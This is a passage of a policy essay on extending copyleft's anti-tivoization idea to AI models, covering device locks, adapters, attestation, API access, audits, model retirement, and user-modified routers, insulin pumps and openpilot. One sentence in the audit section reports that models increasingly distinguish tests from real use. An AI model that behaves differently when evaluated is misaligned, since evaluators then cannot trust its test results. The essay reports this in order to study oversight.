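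A rule modelled closely on GPLv3 might not get the owner this compiler. Corresponding Source excludes general-purpose tools that a company uses unmodified, and a speaker company could argue that the chip vendor's compiler is one of them. It is also unclear whether Installation Information would include another company's proprietary software, and the speaker company may not have the right to pass the compiler on. This gap rarely matters for ordinary software, because good free compilers exist for the common processors. For accelerators, a rule would probably have to require that owners be given access to the compiler or to enough documentation to write one.

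### Fitting a model into memory

No permission will help if the model is too big. As an illustration, a model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each takes:

3 × 10⁹ × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5 × 10⁹ bytes, or 1.5 GB

A model with 3 billion weights would take 6 GB at 16 bits per weight and 1.5 GB at 4 bits. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* reports that Apple compressed most of its 2025 on-device model to 2 bits per weight, which would be about 0.75 GB for 3 billion weights. The device also needs memory for the conversation and its other tasks. A speaker with 1 GB of memory could not hold the 4-bit model even if its maker removed every lock.

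Makers can also design a model around a particular device's memory. Apple keeps its 20-billion-weight model in flash storage, which is plentiful, and loads only 1 to 4 billion weights into working memory, depending on the request. At 4 bits per weight, the whole model would take 10 GB and the loaded part 0.5 to 2 GB. Flash is too slow to swap weights for every token, so the model selects a set for the whole prompt and changes it only occasionally. An ordinary 20-billion-weight model from the internet doesn't load its weights this way, so the owner might have to install a much smaller one.

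Adapters need far less room. A common type, the low-rank adapter or LoRA, represents the change to a large square matrix of weights as the product of two thin matrices. If the large matrix measures 3,072 by 3,072 and the adapter has rank 16, one thin matrix measures 3,072 by 16 and the other 16 by 3,072. Together they have 98,304 weights, compared with about 9.4 million in the original. Suppose the adapter changes four such matrices in each of a model's 28 layers:

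98,304 × 4 × 28 = 11,010,048 weights

At 16 bits each, that is 22 MB, less than a sixtieth of the 1.5 GB model. Real adapters can be larger, and Apple's took about 160 MB each. Even at that size, a phone could store adapters for several family members with different accents. The family would need new adapters whenever the maker replaced the base model, unless the maker let them keep the old one. Early access to the new model would give them time to retrain.

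### Services that check the device

An owner may get her model running and then find that her bank's app has stopped working. The reason is often remote attestation, a cryptographic report that shows others what software a device is running. When the device starts, it records fingerprints of the software it loads. The bank's server sends a random number, and the device signs the fingerprints and that number with a secret key that stays inside its chip. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The server then checks whether the bank accepts that software.

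A device with an altered operating system can still send a truthful report of its software, but the bank may reject it. The maker can't fix this by giving the owner a key, since the bank chooses what to trust. The owner needs either the bank to accept her software or a law that limits what banks may demand. Corbet notes that some Android devices can no longer attest to their software once the owner replaces it, and that some apps may then not run.

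The same kind of check can disable the built-in model. Google's documentation states that its interface to Gemini Nano "does not support devices with unlocked bootloaders". Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2025) describes this as an old restriction that Google had finally made explicit. An earlier Android Authority report on Pixel phones linked the problem to a check on Google's servers, and users found that the AI features came back when they relocked the bootloader. An owner who unlocks her phone to change something unrelated can therefore lose the built-in model. GPLv3 would probably allow this, because the model, like TiVo's proprietary application, isn't part of a GPLv3 program.

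Makers could avoid much of the trouble by leaving replaceable models out of the report the device sends the bank. If the bank's check covers the operating system, and the owner's model is a separate file with no access to the banking app, changing the model need not affect the result.

### Models fixed in silicon

Some chips can't take a different model. In February 2026 the chip company Taalas introduced the HC1, which has the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits rather than loaded from memory. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* confirms that it can't run any other model. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported that AMD, a much larger chipmaker, bought the company in August. The benefit of the design is speed, which Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) puts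 at nearly 17,000 tokens a second, about 48 times as fast as Nvidia's chips.

*AI baked into silicon* recommends such chips for wearable devices, but the HC1 draws about 200 watts, which would empty a typical 15-watt-hour phone battery in under five minutes. Smaller versions might suit a toy or a speaker.

If a speaker company used a chip like this, and GPLv3 covered the weights, the ROM exemption would seem to apply, because nobody can install modified weights on the device. But Taalas says the chip supports low-rank adapters, which can change a model's answers a great deal. If the company could send out new adapters and reject the owner's, it would keep a power to modify the model that the owner lacked. The company could reply that an adapter is a separate file and that the original weights never change. GPLv3's wording doesn't settle this, though the FSF's principle of equal power clearly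 favours the owner.

A rule for AI should therefore exempt only the parts that nobody can change. A speaker company might freeze the weights but still control the assistant through adapters, filters or standing instructions, and the owner should get the same access to those that the company has.

The exemption would give most phone makers too little reason to build unchangeable models. They would lose the ability to correct faults and improve the model, which is worth much more to them than keeping owners out. A toy company that never meant to update its product would lose nothing, but it would also gain little, since it could already avoid the duty by leaving itself no way to install changes.

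The exemption is more worrying when a company wants customers to buy a new device every year. According to *AI baked into silicon*, Taalas needs to change only two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers to fit another model, and *Taalas HC1* reports that turning a new model into working hardware takes about two months. A speaker company could put the latest model in each year's product and leave last year's customers with the old one. A rule could discourage this by requiring the company to let owners bypass the fixed model and connect the microphone and loudspeaker to another one, perhaps on a home computer, which they could do without access to the chip.

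### Opening a device without the maker's key

For devices whose software can change, makers have several ways to let owners in while keeping their own signing key secret. They cost the owner different things:

| Arrangement | What the owner loses | Would GPLv3 accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer mode, as on a Chromebook | Some of the original features, and some protection against tampering | Yes, if the modified GPLv3 program itself still works fully |
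| Separate developer key, as at Sophos | Proprietary features, and control of any part the key can't replace | Yes, for the programs that the key lets her replace |
| A key that the owner creates | Access to services that trust only the maker's software | Yes, if the device runs her GPLv3 programs without restriction |
| Protected and open parts | Control of the protected part | Yes, if the protected part has no GPLv3 program that others can still update |

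A Chromebook in developer mode accepts software its owner installs, but some features stop working. The mode is simple to use and suits someone who wants to experiment. A similar mode would suit the speaker's owner badly if the music player and alarms disappeared along with the old assistant. The change may also be permanent. Kuhn and Webster point out that a route back to the original state could let malware in, and that GPLv3 allows makers to omit that route. An owner who found her Welsh model worse than the old assistant would then be unable to switch back.

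One of Corbet's readers described Sophos access points that come with more help: a download with the tools for building the open-source parts, instructions, a list of the features that will be missing, and a developer signing key. The key works only after someone connects a cable and turns on developer mode. The owner can't replace the bootloader, which the reader considers a reasonable compromise. GPLv3 would not allow this restriction if the bootloader were a GPLv3 program on a consumer device and Sophos could still update it.

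Because Sophos publishes the private half of the key, anyone can sign software that a device in developer mode will accept. If the owner creates her own key instead, the device still rejects a stranger's software. Many PCs already let owners do this. But she has to keep the key safe. Anyone who steals it can sign software for her device, and if she loses it, she may have to reset the device before she can change anything again. For a family with a smart speaker, an ordinary developer mode may be more realistic.

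A manufacturer could divide a device so that owners can replace some of its software but not all of it. Another of Corbet's readers, who has worked on potentially dangerous products, doubts that owners would test their changes as thoroughly as her employers did. She proposes a "safe" part that only the holder of a secret key can change and an "open" part that owners can reinstall, and she suspects that many products already have an undocumented division like this. On a phone, the safe part might control the radio and payments, while the open part runs the dictation model.

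The result depends on who decides which parts of the device are locked. A speaker company could lock its assistant and let the owner change only the clock display. GPLv3 prevents this for the programs it covers, but it doesn't cover a proprietary model, so a rule for AI would have to make the company give a reason for locking each part, such as a danger to other people.

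## Does the argument extend to models reached through an API?

A speaker company can avoid justifying its locks by running the model on its own servers instead of in the speaker. The speaker then records a request, sends it to the servers and plays the answer. The owner might be free to change everything inside the speaker and still have no control over the assistant.

The anti-tivoization clause does not help a device owner who reaches a model through an API, because three of its conditions are not met. The company conveys nothing by answering requests, the owner never gets possession of the machine that runs the model, and that machine is usually a rack of data-centre accelerators, which is not a User Product.

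Extending the clause to data-centre hardware would not change much for someone who uses a model through an API. A company that sold servers containing GPLv3 software would then owe Installation Information to the operator who bought them, but the operator's users would still have no claim to it.

Many products split the work between a small model on the device and a larger one on a server. The clause can help users of these products if the program that sends the requests is under GPLv3. The owner of a locked speaker, for example, would have a right to install a modified version of that program. She could make it remove names from her requests, ask her before it uploads a recording, or send the harder requests to a different company's model. It is unclear whether the maker must keep answering requests from a modified speaker, but that matters less if she can use another server. She still can't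 change how the maker's remote model behaves.

### Section 13 of the Affero GPL

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) knew about this gap when it drafted GPLv3. Some developers wanted the licence to make companies share the source of programs they ran as network services. Many commercial users opposed even letting individual programmers add such a condition to their own code. The FSF thought including the condition in GPLv3 would be "too drastic", so it put the condition in a separate licence, the AGPLv3, and allowed programmers to combine code under the two licences.

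Section 13 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) requires anyone who modifies a program covered by the license and lets people use the modified version over a network to offer those users its Corresponding Source at no charge.

Suppose a company takes an AGPLv3 program that runs a language model, adds code that inserts adverts into the answers, and opens the service to the public. Any user can download the source, remove the advert code and run that version on her own server, but the adverts will continue on the company's server. Section 13 does not entitle her to Installation Information, which the licence requires only for User Products transferred to someone else. The source includes installation scripts, but she can't use them to change the company's service without access to its machine.

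The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* says the licence exists mainly for developers, who might otherwise never see the improvements that a company makes to their program and runs only on its own server. Having the source doesn't let users control the server or find out what other software on it may be examining or changing their data. The GNU Project sees no sensible licence condition that would solve this problem, and advises people to refuse such services.

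### Stallman's argument about remote services

Stallman calls the problem Service as a Software Substitute (SaaSS), and in *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* he explains how it differs from proprietary software. Users of a proprietary program have a copy that is difficult or illegal to change, but users of a remote service don't have the copy that does their computing. Even if the server runs free software, only the operator can change that copy. Users also have to send the operator their data, and the operator can change the program at any time without telling them.

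His test for which services this applies to is whether you could do the job without contacting anyone else's computer if you had free copies of all the necessary software, all the data, and computers as powerful as you liked. If you could, it is your own computing and you deserve to control it. Translating a letter meets this test, but buying a coat online does not, because the shop has to take part.

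Stallman applies the argument to chatbots in Hall's *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*. He says most of the language models people hear about run only on a company's computers, where users can't even patch the binary. A model released with all its training inputs might qualify as free software, but users still wouldn't control a copy of it on someone else's server.

The argument is convincing for a dictation service, which does a job that a phone could do by itself. It is harder to apply to the largest models. The test assumes the user has unlimited computers, and Stallman insists that a service is still SaaSS if she turned to it because she couldn't get the computer she needed, even though refusing it would mean going without. Search engines also complicate the argument. Stallman exempts them because their users are looking through a collection of data that isn't theirs, and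 someone who asks a chatbot about medieval Wales is arguably doing something similar.

He concedes that a rented server counts as the user's own if she controls what software it runs. For AI, this means she can avoid SaaSS without owning a data centre, but she needs a copy of the weights.

### One copy, many users

The right to install modified software has no direct equivalent for models reached through an API. A television owner who installs bad software spoils only her own television, but a customer who changed the weights on a provider's server would change the answers that everyone else gets.

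It doesn't rule out personal versions, though. A server can keep one copy of the main weights and apply a different adapter to each customer's requests. With the 22 MB adapter calculated earlier, a million customers would need:

1,000,000 × 22 MB = 22 TB

Storing a separate 1.5 GB copy of the model for each of a million users would take 1,500 TB. Users could instead share the model's weights and each have a separate adapter, a small set of added weights. Adapters would still slow the service somewhat and give the provider some administrative work, but the fact that users share the weights doesn't justify refusing all modification.

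API users also depend on the company more than device owners do. Hatta writes that the vendor of a remote coding assistant can change the model, withdraw it, censor requests, log the customer's code, or insert behaviour that the customer can't audit. A locked speaker that runs its own model may at least keep working if the maker stops supporting it.

### Inspecting a remote model

A right to inspect need not mean a right to take the weights away. Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set them out roughly like this:

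| Access | What the investigator can use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Requests and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Evidence of how the model behaves on the inputs she tries |
| Grey-box | Also the probabilities of words, some internal activity, and fine-tuning on her own data | Better estimates of rare behaviour, and signs of abilities that training has hidden |
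| White-box | Also full internal activity, and the calculations that show how each weight affects an answer | Tests of what causes a behaviour, and a much faster search for hidden triggers |

The difference between the first two levels can be large. Suppose the talking toy now uses a remote model, which recommends the maker's products in one of every 10,000 answers to a particular question. With black-box access, the parent's researcher would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it happen even once:

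1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the provider let her see the probability of any reply she specified, she could check a suspected recommendation with one request, though she would still have to guess the wording.

Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can offer some of the deeper tests through a special API while keeping the weights on its servers. However, an investigator may be able to work out details of the architecture from the probabilities, and white-box access makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. To reduce these risks, the researchers suggest audit trails, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, which are workable for a few auditors but not for every customer.

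Business customers can see some things that auditors often can't. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) considers a company that builds a product on another company's model and has the logs, the standing instructions, the documents the system looked up and the record of any tools it used. An insurer could therefore discover that its claims assistant wrongly rejected a claim because it retrieved an outdated policy, while the claimant would see only the assistant's answer.

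Outside testers have had limited access and little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that their access is often black-box only and depends on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. More time wouldn't solve every problem, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues.

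Ordinary customers may not even have permission to test the models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API and found that six had terms that restricted benchmarking or might do so. Cohere expressly prohibited it, while the other five had broader bans on using the service to compete with them. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. OpenAI is not a typical customer, but a small research group would have less means to contest a loss of access.

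### Knowing which model answered

An investigator who uses a model through an API has no file to fingerprint and must rely on the provider to say which model answered. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers let an outsider verify that the model it served was the one in its safety report. Seven published numerical safety results, but OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for instance, used general names such as "gpt-5-thinking" and did not identify the dated version that customers could request.

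A provider can also change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Even a fixed version may behave differently if the provider changes the filters or standing instructions around it.

Outsiders can look for such changes by regularly asking a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) concludes that this kind of behavioural fingerprinting can eventually detect routine changes. But it can't prove that two models are identical, and a provider that recognised the test questions could adjust a new model to answer them as the old one did.

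Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, goes further. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software for every release its servers run and lists each release's fingerprint in a public log that outsiders can check for tampering. Before sending a request, the phone obtains a remote attestation from the server, signed by a security chip, and checks the software's fingerprint against the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. This reverses the roles in the earlier example of remote attestation, where a bank checked its customer's phone.

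Apple has also released some of the source code and a tool that runs the server software on a Mac with demonstration models. Researchers can debug and even modify the software there. But they can't install their version in Apple's data centre, and an iPhone would refuse to send requests to a server that ran it, because Apple decides which releases go in the log. Users also have to trust Apple's chips. The system gives good evidence about how the servers treat people's data, but it does not let anyone correct a model that misunderstands their accent.

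That is still more than section 13 of the AGPLv3 offers in one respect, since a user who receives AGPLv3 source has no technical proof that the server runs it. A rule for remote models could require both the source and the proof, but neither would let users change what the server runs.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without receiving a copy of it. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a version of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that version by name. A publisher could teach a model its house style this way without buying an accelerator or employing anyone who knows how to train models.

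A participant in an online discussion about the text editor Emacs suggested to Stallman that such a model was in some sense the customer's own. In *Is ChatGTP SaaSS?*, Stallman (2023) compared the arrangement to writing a set of patches for a standard program. If the customer could get a copy of the program, apply the patches and run the result, she would control that version. Because she can't take it off the provider's servers, he considered it "SaaSS all the way".

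He is right about control, but he understates what the customer gets. If the publisher only wants the model to write in its house style, it has modified the model successfully. The provider still decides which models customers can fine-tune, which examples it will accept and how long the fine-tuned model will exist. The publisher can keep its examples and train another model on them, but it can't keep the model it has tested and knows how to use.

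Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that the shutdown included customers' fine-tuned versions as well as the original models. Apple's adapters had the same weakness, since they also depended on a model the provider controlled. An owner with her own copy of the weights could have kept using the old version.

### Moving to another model

Replacement is the easiest of the three rights to exercise remotely, because the user doesn't need to change anything on the old provider's servers. Many services accept requests in much the same format, so a developer can often switch by changing an address, a key and the model name.

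Moving everything else can take longer. A company may have hundreds of prompts adjusted to one model, and they may work less well with another. It needs to export its conversation histories and stored documents and repeat any fine-tuning. It might want to train the new model on the old one's answers, but Tan and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. Someone who uses a chatbot through a finished app can't do any of this unless the app offers a choice of model.

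Switching providers gives the user a different landlord. An open-weight model gives her more, since she can run it at home, rent accelerators for it or pay any of several hosts. But Tan and colleagues call open weights "inert" without the computers and software to run them. As an illustration, a model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each takes 500 GB. With accelerators that have 80 GB of memory, she would need at least seven just to hold it. At $2 an hour each, renting them would cost:

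7 × $2 × 24 × 30 = $10,080 a month

A household would never pay that, but a university or a group of small companies might. Most people would use a host that spreads the cost over many customers, and would have to trust it to run the model properly. The host may round the weights, as device makers do. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of the seven hosts they examined, Together AI, disclosed the precision at which it ran each model. Another, Replicate, identifies each version by a fingerprint of its contents and keeps old versions available. A customer can ask for the version she tested, but she has to trust Replicate to report the fingerprint honestly.

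Even for some proprietary models, having more than one host can give customers extra time to prepare for a model's withdrawal, though it doesn't prevent it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

### Retired models

People can come to depend heavily on a model they have no right to keep, as they did with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying customers within days after they protested, and withdrew it again in February 2026. Eight months later its supporters were still campaigning, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). By then OpenAI had scheduled the oldest API version to end on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the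 API.

Users are having the same argument over a newer model. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of GPT-5.6 consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. OpenAI may well have better measurements than they do, but someone who prefers an old word processor can usually keep using it, whatever the developer thinks of the new one.

Providers' promises about retired models mostly concern notice and storage. Anthropic promises API customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also promised to preserve the weights of these models for as long as the company exists. A retired model could therefore be brought back, but the promise doesn't entitle customers to use it in the meantime or to receive a copy.

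In October 2026 a GPT-4o supporter who calls himself BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release the weights of models it has retired. 量子位 reports that he did not ask for the training data, the training methods or OpenAI's internal tools, and that he compared his request to asking for the finished dish without the recipe. If OpenAI released the weights, supporters could pay a host to run GPT-4o, and OpenAI would not have to keep serving it.

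His proposal resembles copyleft's duty to supply source code more than the anti-tivoization clause, because GPT-4o's users lack a copy of the model and aren't blocked by a lock on their own devices. It also avoids the best argument against letting users change a remote model, which is that other people share the same copy. Once OpenAI has stopped serving GPT-4o, a person who modifies it affects nobody else's copy. OpenAI could still object that releasing the weights would reveal trade secrets or let people remove the model's safeguards.

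## What happened when users could modify safety-critical devices?

Installing bad software in a car or an insulin system could kill someone, a far more serious risk than getting bad answers from a speaker's AI model. Makers of such safety-critical products often give safety as the reason for locking their software. Some owners have modified these products anyway, so there is some evidence about the results.

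### Wi-Fi routers

Owners who replace a Wi-Fi router's software with a free system such as OpenWrt or DD-WRT usually want security updates or more control over their home network, but the same software can also change the radio's power and channel. Airport weather radars share some of Wi-Fi's 5 GHz channels, so a router on those channels has to listen for radar and switch channels if it detects any.

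According to the US Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) summary in the Federal Register (2014), a major cause of interference with the radars was devices that owners had illegally modified to use the radar band without listening first. The owners gained an extra channel by putting air passengers at risk without the passengers' knowledge. In March 2014 the FCC required makers of 5 GHz devices to prevent software changes that would take the radio outside its approved limits, but let them choose how.

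The rule was about the radio, but the FCC asked makers in its guidance how they prevented "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". In July 2015 the FCC also proposed applying software controls to many more devices. An article from the prpl Foundation (2015) included a warning that a maker in a hurry would lock everything because that was easiest. Thousands of people sent the FCC comments. Its chief engineer replied in *Clearing the Air on Wi-Fi Software Updates* (Knapp, 2015) that the proposal was not meant to make companies block all modifications, and the FCC rewrote the question that had mentioned DD-WRT.

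By then the router maker TP-Link had begun to lock out other people's software, according to the digital rights group EFF. Linksys worked with open-source developers to keep its routers open under the same rules. So the rules did not force makers to lock the whole device, though they made doing so tempting.

In August 2016 TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle an FCC case about a different fault, a router setting that let users select another country and so exceed American power limits. EFF and Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) places the violation in the 2.4 GHz band, while a law firm's post, CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty* (2016), says 5 GHz. In the settlement, TP-Link agreed to work with open-source developers and chip companies so that customers could install other software.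 This duty came from the settlement and applied only to TP-Link, since, as the CommLawBlog post points out, no FCC rule requires a router to accept such software.

TP-Link then announced that outside developers would have to show that their software gave no access to the radio's frequency or power controls. That is a reasonable requirement, but it lets TP-Link decide whether developers have met it.

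Locking only a router's radio can also be difficult, because locking the software inside the radio chip may leave some radio functions exposed in the main operating system. Wunderlich (2016), in *FCC killing open platforms and inovations*, explained that with one common driver for Wi-Fi chips, the main operating system detected radar. An owner could therefore switch off radar detection without changing the chip's software. The maker would have to move radar detection into the locked software before it could safely open the rest.

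The FCC had good evidence that modified radios caused interference. It is much less clear that locking the whole router prevented more interference than locking only the radio would have. The FCC's *Review of the Commission’s Equipment Authorization Proceedings* (2017) listed the wider rules on software changes among the matters the agency had put off.

A full lock also creates a safety risk, because the owner can't repair the software once the maker stops. In March 2026 the FCC banned the sale of new models of foreign-made home routers on security grounds, but allowed makers to update existing models until at least March 2027. Gingerich (2026), in *What the FCC router ban means for FOSS*, sees nothing in the decision that stops owners from installing their own software, and notes that OpenWrt supports many routers for 10 or 15 years after release.

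### Insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, but a large overdose can kill them. Many wear a pump that delivers insulin and a sensor that measures their blood sugar every few minutes. In the 2010s, some patients grew tired of waiting for a product that connected the two and wrote programs that used the sensor's readings to adjust the pump automatically. The Free Software Foundation had left implants out of GPLv3's definition of a User Product, partly because of concerns about reckless changes to medical devices. These patients were modifying medical devices themselves, though theirs were worn outside the body rather than implanted.

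Many early do-it-yourself insulin delivery systems relied on old Medtronic pumps with a security flaw that let other devices send them commands. Patients used the flaw because they had no official way to send those commands. In 2019 Medtronic recalled the pumps because an attacker could have used the same flaw. If the pumps had accepted commands signed with a key that the patient controlled, patients could have had the same access without the flaw.

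Most of these systems left the pump's internal software unchanged, so the pump's maximum dose still applied. OpenAPS, one of the first, changed the rate of insulin for only a short period at a time. If the program crashed or lost contact with the pump, the pump soon returned to its normal rate.

The best evidence on safety comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand with 97 participants, 48 of them children aged 7 to 15. In the trial, 44 people used a pump and a sensor with a modified version of AndroidAPS, an open-source phone app that doses insulin automatically. The other 53 used a pump and a sensor without the app. The main measure was the share of time participants' blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the usual target range, in the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

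| Group | Time in range at the start | Time in range at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source system | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor only | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment, the difference between the groups was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.2 to 18.8. That is a large benefit for the patient:

0.14 × 24 hours ≈ 3 hours 21 minutes more in range each day

Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small to rule out rare accidents. The open-source group had about 20 years of use between them (44 people × 24 weeks). If the true rate of serious accidents were one for every seven years of use, the chance of seeing none would still be:

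e^(−20/7) ≈ 0.06

CREATE also compared automation with no automation, so it doesn't show that open software is safer than a company's software. The researchers chose one version for everybody, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when a patient edits the dosing code herself.

Smaller studies do compare these systems with commercial ones. *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a second randomised trial of AndroidAPS, with 20 participants and four-week periods. It reports results similar to those of commercial systems and no safety concerns, though de Bock also worked on CREATE. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a British study of patients' records in which 30 users of home-built systems had glucose levels in range 78.5% of the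 time, against 68.2% for 38 users of a Medtronic system. But the patients chose their own systems, and the more confident ones may have chosen to build theirs.

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned diabetes patients to use only devices it had reviewed, after a patient using an unauthorised dosing system accidentally overdosed and needed medical attention. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019), the FDA was concerned that nobody had tested the parts together, although it had generally approved them separately. The patient, who survived, had also been using an illegally marketed glucose monitor, so the accident isn't clear evidence against the dosing program.

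The FDA later cleared a version of one of these programs, Loop, which is open source and runs on the iPhone. Tidepool, a nonprofit, applied for clearance of its version in 2020. The FDA granted it on 23 January 2023, according to an abstract on Stanford Health Care's website. Companies keep their own dosing algorithms secret, the abstract notes, even though these make life-and-death decisions.

Patients could not use the program when it was cleared because they had no compatible pump. The FDA has separate categories for pumps, sensors and dosing programs that can work with other companies' parts. Look's *Tidepool Loop has received FDA clearance* describes this as a modular system. In principle, it lets a patient replace the program and keep the pump. But MedTech Dive reported that the pump makers Medtronic and Insulet were no longer launch partners, and that the only such pumps on sale were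 cleared to work with their own makers' programs. Twiist, a new pump that uses Tidepool's program, was cleared in 2024 and is now on sale across the United States, according to HME News' *Sequel Med Tech’s twiist now available nationwide*.

A program that began with patients is now an ordinary medical product, but the clearance covers only the version that Tidepool submitted. A patient who changes the code is again using uncleared software, as she was in 2019.

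### Driver assistance

The closest example to a user-replaceable AI model is openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system from the American company comma.ai. A neural network uses video from a windscreen camera to work out a path for the car. The software steers, brakes and accelerates through the car's own electronics, while the driver is supposed to stay ready to take over.

Comma first planned to sell a finished product. In October 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered the company to answer questions about it, out of concern for customers and other road users. The founder, George Hotz, cancelled the product the next day and published the software about a month later. Comma now sells the hardware, and owners install openpilot by typing in a web address. They can install a fork, someone else's modified version, the same way. Some forks let them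 choose between several driving models, though comma trained most of these.

NHTSA seems to have taken no public enforcement action against openpilot since then. American law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses from disabling a car's required safety equipment, but the ban generally doesn't apply to people working on their own cars. In 2018 NHTSA did order a company to stop selling a weight that clipped to a Tesla's steering wheel and made the car register the driver's hands even when they were off the wheel. NHTSA could act quickly because one company was selling the device.

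Openpilot has two main protections against a bad model. A separate small processor checks each command sent to the car and blocks steering or braking beyond set limits. That prevents a violent swerve, but a car can drift into oncoming traffic without exceeding any limit. The second protection is therefore the driver, and a camera monitors whether she is paying attention.

That is why openpilot's safety policy tells developers of forks not to disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. If they do, comma bans them and their users from its servers. The fork still works in the car, so the owner loses only online services such as stored recordings of her drives. Comma presumably has to rely on what the fork reports about itself, which a determined developer could falsify. The ban is a mild penalty, but it lets comma discourage the most dangerous change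 without locking the device. GPLv3 might not allow a company to impose the same ban, since weakening driver monitoring doesn't harm the network. This doesn't affect openpilot, whose licence is permissive.

There is little sound safety data. In 2020 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, rated comma's device above every carmaker's system it tested, largely because of how well it kept drivers engaged. But it tested comma's own version, not the forks. Comma reports that its users have driven more than 100 million miles. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have about a 30% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. Crash rates for particular versions on comparable roads would be far more informative, but nobody seems to have published them.

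### The maker's tests

Carmakers worried that GPLv3 would force them to let owners make such modifications to any car. Kuhn and Webster's answer is a car that won't drive once its owner has unlocked the entertainment system. This requires the engine's controller to check that system's software each time the car starts. They add that a maker should want this check whatever licence it uses. If certified mechanics can update the entertainment system, other people will probably find a way too, and some of them will be hostile.

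This is a good answer to the worry about liability if the engine and brakes contain no GPLv3 software, but it is less useful to an owner who wants to run her own software and still drive the car.

A stronger argument for locks is that owners can't test their changes the way makers do. The reader of Corbet's article who proposed dividing devices into "safe" and "open" parts said her employers had tested each unit, board and component and then the whole system, following a formal analysis of everything that might fail.

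Another reader replied that protection against fire or electric shock should normally be in the hardware, where no software change can remove it, but that owners should be free to risk damage that stays inside the device. A third reader explained why hardware isn't always enough. A safety switch has to cut the power when a damaged cable produces an electric arc, but ordinary relays produce harmless arcs all the time. Simple hardware can detect an arc but can't easily tell which kind it is. If the switch trips every few minutes, people bypass it, so the maker uses carefully tested software to distinguish dangerous arcs from harmless ones.

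The testing argument is hard to answer when the dangerous failure is rare. An owner who drives for 50 hours with a new driving model will discover that it brakes too late at traffic lights, but probably not that it fails to recognise an overturned lorry. She won't find that failure by reading the model's weights either.

But few owners write their own software. Most install a version that a project has tested and thousands of others use, so how well the project tests matters more than how careful the owner is. A small project can't match a carmaker's budget, but it can publish its tests and report its accidents, which carmakers often don't do.

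### Who is at risk, and who would notice

| Product | Who bears the risk | Can the maker isolate the dangerous part? | Who would notice a bad change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | People who depend on the radar | Yes, if radar detection is behind the lock | Investigators who trace the interference |
| Insulin system | The patient | Partly, because the pump can cap the dose | The patient, from her sensor |
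| Driver assistance | The driver and everyone nearby | Partly, because a separate processor can limit the controls | The driver, if she is watching |
| Car entertainment system | Road users, if it can reach the controls | Yes, if the maker cuts it off from them | The car, when it starts |

The insulin users had the most reason to be careful, since a mistake would hurt them first and their sensors would usually show it within hours. A child whose parents build a system, however, bears the risk without having made the choice. A router's owner has much less reason for care, because she may never learn that she has disturbed a radar. The FCC considered requiring routers to transmit an identifier, which its experience suggested would help locate the source of interference. It decided the benefit did not justify the cost and relied on prevention instead.

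The maker of a device with an AI model could separate the model from the parts that can do harm, and lock only those parts. For example, a heating system could let its owner install any model, as long as a locked controller kept the boiler within safe temperatures. This works when someone can state the limit in advance, but nobody can write such a limit for good driving or for everything a general-purpose model might help a person do.

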